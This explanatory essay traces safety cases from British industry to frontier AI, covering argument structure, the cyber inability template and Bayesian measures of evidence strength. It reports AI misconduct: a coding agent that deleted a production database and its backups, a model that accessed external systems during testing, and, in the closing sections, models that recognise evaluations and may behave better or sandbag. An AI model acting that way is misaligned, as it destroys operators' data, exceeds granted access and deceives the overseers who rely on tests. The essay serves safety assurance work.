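# Safety cases for AI systems: linking evidence to safety claims, answering doubts and keeping the argument current

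## What a safety case is and why AI developers began to write them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which covers other critical properties such as security and reliability (Rushby, 2016). British operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, mostly because regulators would not let them operate otherwise. Developers of the most capable AI systems adopted the idea around 2024.

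The word "acceptably" means that a case does not have to prove the system can never do harm, and "given" means that a case for one use does not automatically cover another. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which many later writers repeat, adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", so a reader must be able to follow it as well as believe it.

Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, uses the example of whether his car is roadworthy. Most cars in Britain need a yearly inspection, the MOT test. His passed in April 2026 with two advisory notes from the examiner, for a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. Suppose he wants to drive 300 miles on motorways. The brake readings from the inspection are test results, but they don't establish how good a reading has to be for such a trip. The inspection sheet is a checklist, which shows that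 the examiner looked at every item but helps only as far as the list is a good one. He might also keep a risk register, a table of things that could go wrong (the tyre deflates at speed), with the likelihood and severity of each and who should deal with it. All of this is useful, but none of it establishes whether the car is safe enough for this trip. To make a safety case, he would have to claim that it is, and explain why the readings, the inspection and the handling of each risk together justify that claim. A passenger could then object to a particular step in the argument, most likely the one about the tyre.

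Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, make the same distinction for AI. A safety case argues for an outcome, that the risk is acceptable, and a record of the good practices a developer followed is no substitute for that argument. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

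### The parts of the argument

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is the one the whole case supports, such as "this car is safe enough for a 300-mile motorway trip next week". The author breaks it into smaller claims, about the brakes, the tyres and so on, until each is small enough to check. *Evidence* is a result, record or observation that the author offers to support one of these lowest claims. For example, the examiner's brake readings are evidence that the brakes work.

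An *argument step* connects a claim to the smaller claims or evidence that support it. "The brakes, tyres, steering and lights are sound, so the car is safe enough" is one step. It holds only if no other part of the car could fail on this trip and cause a serious accident. People usually leave such a condition unsaid in conversation. When stated, it is called a *side-claim*, or warrant. Writers often notice that a side-claim is false when they write it down.

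A *defeater* is a specific, recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, a nail in a tyre is a defeater for the claim that the tyres will last the journey. General unease about old cars does not count, because nobody could investigate it.

### From prescriptive rules to a duty to argue

Until the mid-1970s, British law on workplace safety consisted largely of detailed rules that legislators had added since the Industrial Revolution, usually after something had gone wrong. A firm demonstrated that its equipment was safe by showing that it met these rules. Stroud complains that the law kept falling behind new technology. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) also report in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* the criticism that firms could follow the bureaucratic procedures without properly understanding their own risks. The Health and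 Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set a goal and left open how to reach it, but an operator who chooses the method also has to explain why it is good enough. Rushby (2015) observes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that a prescriptive standard essentially specifies the evidence a firm must produce, and that an assurance case is new in making the argument explicit too.

The nuclear industry had adopted safety cases earlier. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and revised it in 1965, which historians usually take as the formal beginning of the practice. According to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the conditions attached to each site licence now require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and arrangements for reviewing it periodically. The documents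 could carry great weight. A public inquiry set up in 1983 to examine an American reactor design worked largely from the pre-construction safety case, and took almost two years over it.

The practice spread because of an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, which led to the deaths of 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Stroud traces the original concept to this inquiry, though the nuclear practice was by then more than twenty years old. In Cullen's view, a safety case was primarily meant to assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough, and secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

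Railways followed in 1994. Fatal accidents at King's Cross and Clapham had already changed how the industry assessed risk, and privatisation was splitting the national railway among many companies. The new regulations helped these companies coordinate by having the company in charge of the track review and approve the train operators' safety cases. A 1996 revision of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard made safety cases an essential part of procurement, though the later inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft found serious faults in how people had written and checked them. Aviation uses safety cases only in part, though it regularly appears in lists of industries that use them. Providers of air traffic services present them to regulators, but aircraft certification does not require one, as Sujan and colleagues point out.

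These British industries also share a legal standard for what "acceptably safe" means, which engineers call ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It dates from a 1949 court case that followed the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must reduce a risk unless the money and effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Above a certain level of risk the system may not run, and below a second, lower level the operator need do nothing further.

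Early safety cases described a plant and its hazards in ordinary prose. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a London consultancy, developed structured formats for the argument. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces both efforts to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 book *The Uses of Argument* dealt with how people justify claims outside formal logic. In Toulmin's best-known example, the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject, and the ground is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which links the ground to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the statutes provide its backing. Toulmin qualifies the claim with "presumably" and adds a rebuttal, which is an exception for the case where both Harry's parents were aliens. Formal logic would require a premise without exceptions,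 which practical arguments seldom have.

Evidence, side-claims and defeaters correspond closely to Toulmin's grounds, warrants and rebuttals. The York group's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Adelard's Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) both draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A "goal" in GSN is a claim in CAE. The choice between them probably matters little. Rushby remarked in 2016 that industrial cases were usually free-form anyway, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that the existing notations provide everything an author needs and that the weakness is in how people apply them.

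### How the practice reached AI

Machine learning entered safety cases through products that already needed them or were beginning to. An international standard for vehicle electronics had increased the car industry's interest in safety cases. In England, the health service's information centre required makers of health software to submit a clinical safety case modelled on the defence standard. As such products came to contain learned components, researchers extended the method, and by 2019 they had published reusable argument patterns for machine learning. Most of these systems had a single task, which made it easier to specify what they should do. For a component that detects pedestrians, for example, an engineer can state what it is supposed to detect and on what roads.

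The 2024 proposals covered a broader category, "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Joshua Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They described four types of argument: that the system lacks the ability to cause such harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

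Buhl and colleagues followed in October 2024 with an outline of what such a document might contain. Their hypothetical system has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. An inability argument supports this objective by dividing the dangers into capability "red lines" and offering test results to show that the system crosses none of them. The case also allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. If the system improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues did not present the sketch as sufficient for any real system, and its threshold is an illustration that lacks a legal history like ALARP's.

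The reasons for wanting safety cases were partly practical. AI developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would trigger. But a developer can follow its framework exactly even if the thresholds in it are wrong. A safety case has to include the missing explanation of why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to release. Because the method doesn't prescribe particular tests, it can also remain usable when the technology changes rapidly, unlike a fixed rulebook. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their frameworks.

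Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), engineers from the older safety-case tradition, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI literature borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases but left out much of the method. In their field, a case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Most of the AI proposals concentrate on release, when the developer tests a finished model and argues from what the tests failed to find. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. Unless AI developers also adopt the techniques, the good record claimed for other industries gives them no reason to adopt the name. The criticism is fair about emphasis but somewhat less fair about intent, since Buhl and colleagues mention cases that begin before development, and Clymer and colleagues said that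 theirs could be adapted to decisions about training.

Events in 2026 raised the question of safety arguments during training. An inability argument works only while the model lacks the ability, and by August OpenAI's models were reaching the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, sets out some early guidelines and the company's position that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing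 any such run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The paper therefore describes what OpenAI thinks it should be able to write, and the company conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Requiring the argument before training continues goes some way towards what Feakins and colleagues want.

### Why learning systems are harder to argue about

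The designers of a reactor's protection system can write down what it must do, such as shut the reactor down when the temperature passes a set limit. They can check the design against that requirement and the program against the design. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a general-purpose language model should do, so its developers have no equally firm standard to check it against.

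Developers also don't write the behaviour directly. They choose the data, rewards and instructions, and training produces behaviour that may not match what they intended. Stroud cites an incident from April 2026 in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single operation. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This matters for a safety case because a system's ability to state a rule correctly is poor evidence that it will follow the rule.

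British nuclear engineers justify complex software with two kinds of evidence. The first is "production excellence", meaning that the manufacturer followed best practice and made up for any shortfalls. The second is independent checking, which can include analysis of the program's code. Both are hard to rely on for a trained model. Stroud asks what good practice in production would consist of, and whether independent checkers can do more than black-box testing, in which they supply inputs and observe the outputs.

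The definition also refers to a "given use in a given setting", but frontier systems are typically released to large numbers of people who can use them more or less as they like. Buhl and colleagues accept that the setting in a frontier safety case will often be this open, and the definition allows it. The claim then covers far more situations than anyone can test, so the safety case's author has to argue from the tested situations to the rest.

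AI also changes faster than nuclear engineering. A two-year inquiry into a reactor design could still describe the reactor that was going to be built. AI developers release new models within months, and between releases, further training or better software around a model can change its capabilities.

These difficulties arise even with a modest claim. Suppose a developer says that it could take a dangerous AI system offline within seven days. Someone has to decide what counts as dangerous, and whether "offline" includes copies running on customers' machines. Customers may also have built the system into services that the developer knows little about. If the developer rehearsed the shutdown in spring and it took four days, that result is evidence about the version and infrastructure in use at the time, and may not hold for later ones.

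## Stating the safety claim and building the argument beneath it

Whether a developer could take a dangerous AI system offline within seven days depends partly on how the developer defines "dangerous" and "offline". An author has to define such terms before building the argument, because nobody can look for evidence against a claim without knowing what would make it false.

### Wording the top claim

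Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a reusable argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template doesn't identify a system or define "unacceptable", so a developer has to fill in these details before anyone can test the claim. The completed claim needs to name the system and version, what people will use it for, the setting in which they will have access to it, the harm in question and how much risk is acceptable. It might read: "Until the review in June, version 4.2 of our coding assistant, which registered businesses reach through our servers, has at most a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage."

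These details affect how much the author has to prove. It is easier to make a safety case for a model accessed through the developer's servers than for one whose weights (the numbers that training produced) are released, because anyone can copy released weights and the developer cannot take the copies offline. Stating a narrow use helps only if something keeps customers to it. If a coding assistant will answer questions about anything, the author has to argue that it is safe as a general assistant.

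How much risk is acceptable is partly a moral question, and it also depends on the system's benefits. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests that engineers can look to the performance of an existing system that does the same job, an established standard, or the views of users and experts who know the setting. Developers of frontier AI have few comparable systems or established standards to draw on.

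An author can also choose between an absolute claim and a bounded one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all with the claim that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or lives is at most a stated percentage. The absolute claim is short and needs no threshold, but a single counterexample refutes it. Testing cannot rule out every counterexample, so a careful reader will have less confidence in the claim. The bounded claim is easier to believe because it can still be true if the system occasionally fails. However, the author must defend its numbers by estimating how many people would try to misuse the system, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

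Goemans and colleagues chose not to use a numerical risk threshold in their top claim. They thought that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the science could support. They accept that "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Makers of car electronics and aircraft software have an easier option, because they can support their claims by showing that they followed industry standards, which specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI. But an author who cannot put a probability on the top claim can often still put limits on the claims beneath it. For example, anyone can check the claim "offline within seven days" by timing a rehearsal.

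### Two ways to draw the argument

In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation (CAE), the author writes each claim in its own box, links it to the boxes below through a node that explains the reasoning, and ends each branch at a node that points to evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of node and two kinds of connecting line. A claim is a "goal", the reasoning beneath it is a "strategy", and an item of evidence is a "solution". The other three kinds of node hold background: "context", such as a description of the system, "assumptions", and "justifications", which explain why the author chose a strategy.

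Goemans and colleagues used CAE because it has fewer symbols for a newcomer to learn. GSN is common in older industries, and Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. Feakins and colleagues also drew a GSN argument for a frontier system. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this they consider two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. They divide the argument for each event into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

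CAE and GSN can treat the condition that a step depends on differently, and this can affect the content of an argument. In CAE, the condition is a side-claim, which can have its own evidence like any other claim. An author working in GSN may record the same condition as an assumption, which by convention needs no support. If the condition does need support, the author should write it as another goal.

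### The kinds of argument step

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends building the whole argument from five kinds of step, so that authors are less "bewildered by choice". Two are fairly specialised. Calculation works out one quantity from others, and concretion gives a vague term a definite meaning. Arguments about frontier AI mostly use the other three, which are decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation.

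Decomposition divides a claim into claims about its parts. A developer might divide the risk from a system into cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and argue that each is acceptable. This works only if the list is complete and the acceptability of the parts carries over to the whole. The second condition can fail because several risks that are acceptable separately may add up to one that isn't. Goemans and colleagues therefore include both conditions in the side-claim for this step.

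Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to check with a related claim that is easier to check. For example, "the system is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system fails this set of vulnerability-finding exercises". The side-claim is that the exercises, and the conditions in which evaluators ran them, are representative of the real task. Barrett and colleagues give a bolder example. They replace the claim that a novel cyberattack using AI would not cause more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection with the claim that no novel cyberattack in the past did so. This substitution works only if past attacks are a good guide to attacks with AI. When the reasons for a side-claim are a subject in their own right, as they are here, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend presenting them separately as a "theory" that specialists can review and other safety cases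 can reuse. The safety case's author still has to show that the theory applies to the system at hand.

Evidence incorporation connects a claim to something in the world, such as a test report. A report is not true or false in the way a claim is, so someone has to judge what it establishes. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers test a system at random to show that it is reliable. The first version of the argument goes straight from the test report to a claim about the probability of failure. This hides two judgements, so they split the step in two. Evidence incorporation now goes from the report to the fact that the system passed a certain number of tests, and a substitution then uses statistical theory to get from that fact to a claim about reliability.

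The claim that a system has passed 1,000 tests is too loose, because almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts its failures. The revised claim therefore requires a run of successive tests without failure "and no other failures", which an unreliable system would be much less likely to satisfy.

### Why a step needs its side-claim

Barrett and colleagues, working in a taskforce on AI governance at Arcadia Impact, built the seven-day example to show how such steps fit together. All its details are hypothetical. Reworded slightly, it goes as follows:

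- The developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days at most.
  - Incident monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
  - The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
  - The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.
  - Side-claim: staff carry out these activities in sequence, with no delay between them.

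Without the side-claim, the argument is invalid, because its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. Suppose monitoring takes one day, the update takes five, the updated case waits three days in a director's inbox, and the shutdown takes one. Each team has met its target, but the system was available for ten days.

With the side-claim, two elementary rules of logic are enough. *Conjunction introduction* allows anyone who has established several statements separately to join them with "and". *Modus ponens* allows anyone who has established "P" and "if P, then Q" to conclude Q. Let D, U and O stand for the sub-claims about detection, updating and going offline, S for the side-claim, and T for the seven-day claim:

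1. D, U, O and S are each true, so "D and U and O and S" is true (conjunction introduction).
2. If D and U and O and S, then T, because 1 + 5 + 1 = 7.
3. Therefore T (modus ponens).

Barrett and colleagues treat the conditional in line 2 as part of the side-claim, which is equivalent. They prefer these two rules because people rarely misapply them. A reviewer can check the form of each step in a few seconds and spend the rest of the time checking whether its premises are true.

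This approach is called *natural language deductivism*. The author writes something close to a proof in ordinary language. A safety case is sound by this standard if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step, where the evidence makes a claim likely without guaranteeing it, meets a credibility threshold the author set beforehand. The premises are only reasonable, not certain as in mathematics, so the conclusion is only reasonable too. Evidence incorporation remains inductive, because a successful rehearsal of the shutdown does not guarantee that the next one will succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby want the reasoning above the evidence to be deductive wherever possible, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide".

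Any step in an argument can be made valid by adding a suitable conditional. "This car is red; if a car is red, it is safe on a motorway; so this car is safe on a motorway" is a valid argument. That validity is so easy to achieve is only a weak objection to the method, because the method is meant to get the conditional written down where somebody can dispute it. For example, a reader who sees "with no delay between them" will probably ask whether that holds at weekends.

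Authors often don't know the right side-claim when they begin. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder, in effect "something missing here", and leaving it without evidence. Authors can then work on the rest of the argument, and the gap stays visible until someone fills it.

### The seven-day claim in its place

The seven-day example belongs to one branch of the template by Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. They divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks, which do not. These categories cover every attack by definition, but someone still has to decide which attacks count as novel.

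For conventional attacks, the argument goes down through several levels to a test score. It first breaks down into *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the system would not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

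Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators use *proxy tasks*, exercises whose results should correlate with real ability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The side-claim is that the tasks and the pass mark are adequate. To support the pass mark, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices would score without the AI system, ideally from experiments with real people.

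The author then chooses whether the system will do the tasks alone, do them with a human evaluator overseeing it, or assist human participants. Working alone is worth testing separately because a skilled attacker could build an automated agent around the model that is more capable than the attacker. The branch ends with a claim specific enough for evidence to support directly, which is that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline in a given setup. This claim is paired with a side-claim that the evaluators brought out the system's full ability.

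Novel attacks need a different argument, since evaluators can't write exercises for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. They put evidence for each of these measures directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues built the seven-day argument to link this evidence to the claim. They pair it with a second claim, that a novel attack using AI would cause no more than $1 billion of harm over seven days.

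The expanded branch is clearer than the original, which makes a problem with the top-level claim easier to see. Even if the developer always meets the seven-day limit and the harm always stays below $1 billion, an attack could cost $900 million, so these claims cannot establish that the system poses "no risk" of novel attacks. They could support the weaker claim that a novel attack would do at most $1 billion of damage before the system went offline. Barrett and colleagues did not present the fragment as a strong argument, and they mention that it covers only monetary harm.

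The branch also depends on the setting specified in the top claim. If the developer has released the model's weights, shutting down its own servers doesn't stop the downloaded copies, so the sub-claim about taking the model offline is false however quickly staff respond.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

The template as a whole is an *inability* argument, based on the claim that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A *safeguards* argument, usually called a control argument in the AI literature, relies on outside measures to prevent the harm. A *trustworthiness* argument relies on the system's own good behaviour.

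Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these. The author has to show only that the system fails at certain tasks, and need not predict how it would behave or how well a filter would work against determined attackers. A safeguards argument has to cover people who try to get around each measure, and it fails if someone obtains the model without the measures. A trustworthiness argument needs evidence of how the system behaves in situations nobody has tested, including ones where misbehaviour would be easy.

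A single case can combine different types of argument. The seven-day branch sits within an inability argument, but it covers the possibility that the system might turn out to enable a novel attack, and it relies on the developer's response rather than on the system's inability.

As a system becomes more capable, the inability argument stops holding for one harm at a time. In the template, it fails for vulnerability discovery once the system scores above the apprentice baseline, even if no one has used the system in an attack. It can also fail earlier, if evaluators can no longer show convincingly that the system is below that baseline. A model might exceed the limit for cyberattacks while remaining well below the one for biological weapons. The safety case would then need a safeguards or trustworthiness argument for cyberattacks but could keep the inability argument for biological weapons.

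In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might still be adequate for the frontier systems of the time. They relied on Anthropic's classification, which placed those systems at a level where dangerous capabilities showed early signs but were not yet useful in practice. That assumption is no longer safe for cyberattacks, because in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during the company's own cyber testing. New safety cases for the most capable models will probably need the harder arguments, which are also less developed. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen component arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would extend to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

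### Patterns for systems that learn

Engineers had already worked out how to argue for the safety of machine learning in narrower products. AMLAS, the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, provides a six-stage development process and matching GSN argument patterns. Developers build the argument alongside the component, and may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

Engineers begin with what the whole product needs from the learned component. For a self-driving car, the component might have to identify pedestrians at a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers can't train or test a model against so general a description, so they translate it into measurable requirements. In the guidance's example, the box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Other requirements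 cover robustness, such as recognising people in any pose and over a defined range of lighting. The safety case author has to justify the translation, because a model could meet every measurable requirement and still not do what the safety engineers intended.

The argument about data has its own top claim, that the data are sufficient. The safety case's author supports it by arguing that the data are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness soon becomes hard to achieve. For a model that classifies road signs, 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations. The author should know which combinations are missing from the data and explain why the gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate imbalance with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied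 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women as well.

For training, the author justifies the type of model, its settings and the process that produced it, using a log of decisions that the developers kept as they worked. Internal tests then show whether the chosen model meets the requirements on data it was not trained on.

Verification is a separate argument, based on tests, mathematical proof or both. The people who do it should be sufficiently independent of the developers, and they look for realistic conditions in which the model might fail. They must also keep their data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass the failing examples without fixing the general weakness those examples revealed.

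AMLAS involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied the process to a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that it produces 34 evidence documents. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, takes the safety requirements of the surrounding product as given, and is mainly about models that learn once from labelled examples. A general-purpose language model has no short list of requirements to translate, so the argument lacks its first step.

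Several of the same researchers later proposed a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which they describe as "balanced, integrated and grounded". It is balanced because it addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It integrates the social and technical sides of the case, and it is grounded in older engineering practices such as attention to context and effort in proportion to risk. The argument covers the whole system in its surroundings and is meant for both narrow components and frontier models. An author can use it to decide what a case needs besides an argument about the model.

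### Common faults in construction

The most common fault is probably leaving out a side-claim, and even careful authors do it. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that can't enable these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that any system able to help with a hard attack could also help with an easy one. The assumption is roughly true of people, but AI systems often have uneven abilities, so the argument should state it and support it with evidence.

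*Circularity* occurs when the support for a claim already assumes it. Barrett and colleagues describe an author who cites an evaluation to show that a system lacks some ability, then notices that the evaluation's designers had assumed AI systems lack it. The designers might, for example, have given the system no tools because they thought it couldn't use them. A low score would then be weak evidence that the system lacks the ability. This circularity is easy to miss in a diagram of the argument because the assumption is in the test's design document, not in the diagram's boxes.

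An author *equivocates* by using a word in two senses. In cyber cases, "uplift" is likely to be used this way. Near the top of the argument, a reader will take "the system would not uplift attackers" to mean that it gives them no significant help. Further down in the template, it means that the system does not raise a non-expert to the apprentice's tier. A system that let non-experts carry out ten times as many simple attacks could meet this narrower definition while still giving attackers significant help. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template needs a fuller account of the scale and frequency of attacks.

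The seven-day example has the same fault in how it measures time. The seven-day limit runs from the start of the attack, since it includes the day it takes to detect one. But the historical figure of $1 billion counts only losses in the seven days after detection, so it leaves out earlier damage that the claim it supports needs to include. The one-day limit for going offline has a similar problem. It begins when the top safety claim becomes false, which could mean when the attack begins, or up to six days later, when staff finish revising the case and conclude that the claim no longer holds. The two periods add up to seven days only on the second reading, so the claim should state that reading explicitly.

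Feakins and colleagues also fault the template for placing evidence directly beneath the claim about novel attacks, with no argument between them. A monitoring plan, a revision protocol and an emergency protocol are all relevant to that claim, but readers have to guess how they are supposed to establish it, and may reach different answers. Writing out the sub-claims, as Barrett and colleagues did, forces the author to state how quickly each protocol has to work.

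## Weighing how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim

An argument's lowest claims rest on evidence, and someone has to judge whether each test report or record supports its claim strongly enough.

A high probability of the claim C given the evidence E, written P(C|E), does not necessarily mean that the evidence strongly supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that P(C|E) may be high only because the claim already seemed probable. A mechanic who is 95% sure that a car's brakes work, and then learns that the car is blue, is still 95% sure. P(C|E) is 0.95, but the colour has contributed nothing. Mistaking a high P(C|E) for strong support is harder to notice when the evidence is a long test report.

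They therefore compare belief before the evidence, P(C), with belief after it. Two of the simplest measures come from John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and Ellery Eells in 1982:

- Keynes: log( P(C|E) / P(C) )
- Eells: P(C|E) − P(C)

Both are zero for the colour of the car, positive for evidence that supports the claim and negative for evidence that counts against it.

### A test that an unsafe model can also pass

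Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the prior is 0.5. A safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 475 of the 500 safe ones and 50 of the 500 unsafe ones would pass. Of the 525 that pass, 475 are safe, so a pass raises the evaluator's probability that the model is safe from 0.5 to about 0.90.

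Suppose instead that unsafe models can recognise the test and usually behave well when they do, so that they pass 80% of the time. Then 350 more unsafe models pass, and only 475 of the 875 models that pass are safe. A pass now raises the belief that a model is safe to about 0.54. The test report would look the same in both cases.

Only the probability that an unsafe model passes has changed. A third measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used for codebreaking in the Second World War, depends directly on this probability. It is log( P(E|C) / P(E|¬C) ), where ¬C means that the claim is false. In the example, the ratio inside the logarithm falls from 9.5 to about 1.2.

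The table gives all three measures, with natural logarithms, for this evaluator and for a more trusting one who starts at 0.95.

| Belief before | Unsafe model passes | Belief after a pass | Eells | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

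The trusting evaluator ends at 0.96 after a nearly worthless test, which is higher than the neutral evaluator reaches after a good one. The measures also disagree. By Keynes's measure, the poor test gives the neutral evaluator more support for the claim than the good test gives the trusting one, because confidence that starts at 0.95 can rise only a little. Good's measure gives a test the same weight whatever the evaluator's starting confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures can rank cases differently, but think they will mostly agree when evidence is strong. The table gives some reason for caution about that. An author who set a threshold on Eells's measure alone would reject a good test whenever the reader was already fairly convinced.

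All these probabilities are judgements, and people may not make them well. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors answer in words such as "low" and "high", and suggest asking for the same quantity in two ways. For example, P(C|E)/P(C) must equal P(E|C)/P(E), so an assessor whose answers don't match has made a mistake. In practice, Good's measure is useful because it makes the assessor consider how often an unsafe system would have produced the same result, which a person defending a claim can easily forget to do.

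### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it to people in psychology experiments behaving differently when they know the test conditions. A model might behave better than usual in a test of its conduct. It might also *sandbag* a test of dangerous skills by doing worse than it can.

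Current models recognise tests very often. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of models before release, including Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest public models. In one test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Anthropic had also noticed that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of tests more often than its other recent models. It said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

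Anthropic also examined the model's internal states. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used interpretability tools to read these states, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

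The objection is a good one, because neither 96% nor 43% can replace the 80% in the example, which is how often an unsafe model would pass. A safe model may also consider whether it is being tested without acting any differently. To estimate the missing number, researchers have to change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did something like this with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising tests. According to the summary page *Evaluation Awareness*, the model then cooperated with misuse more often, while the effect on deception was limited. Ordinary tests therefore probably understated how readily that model would cooperate with misuse.

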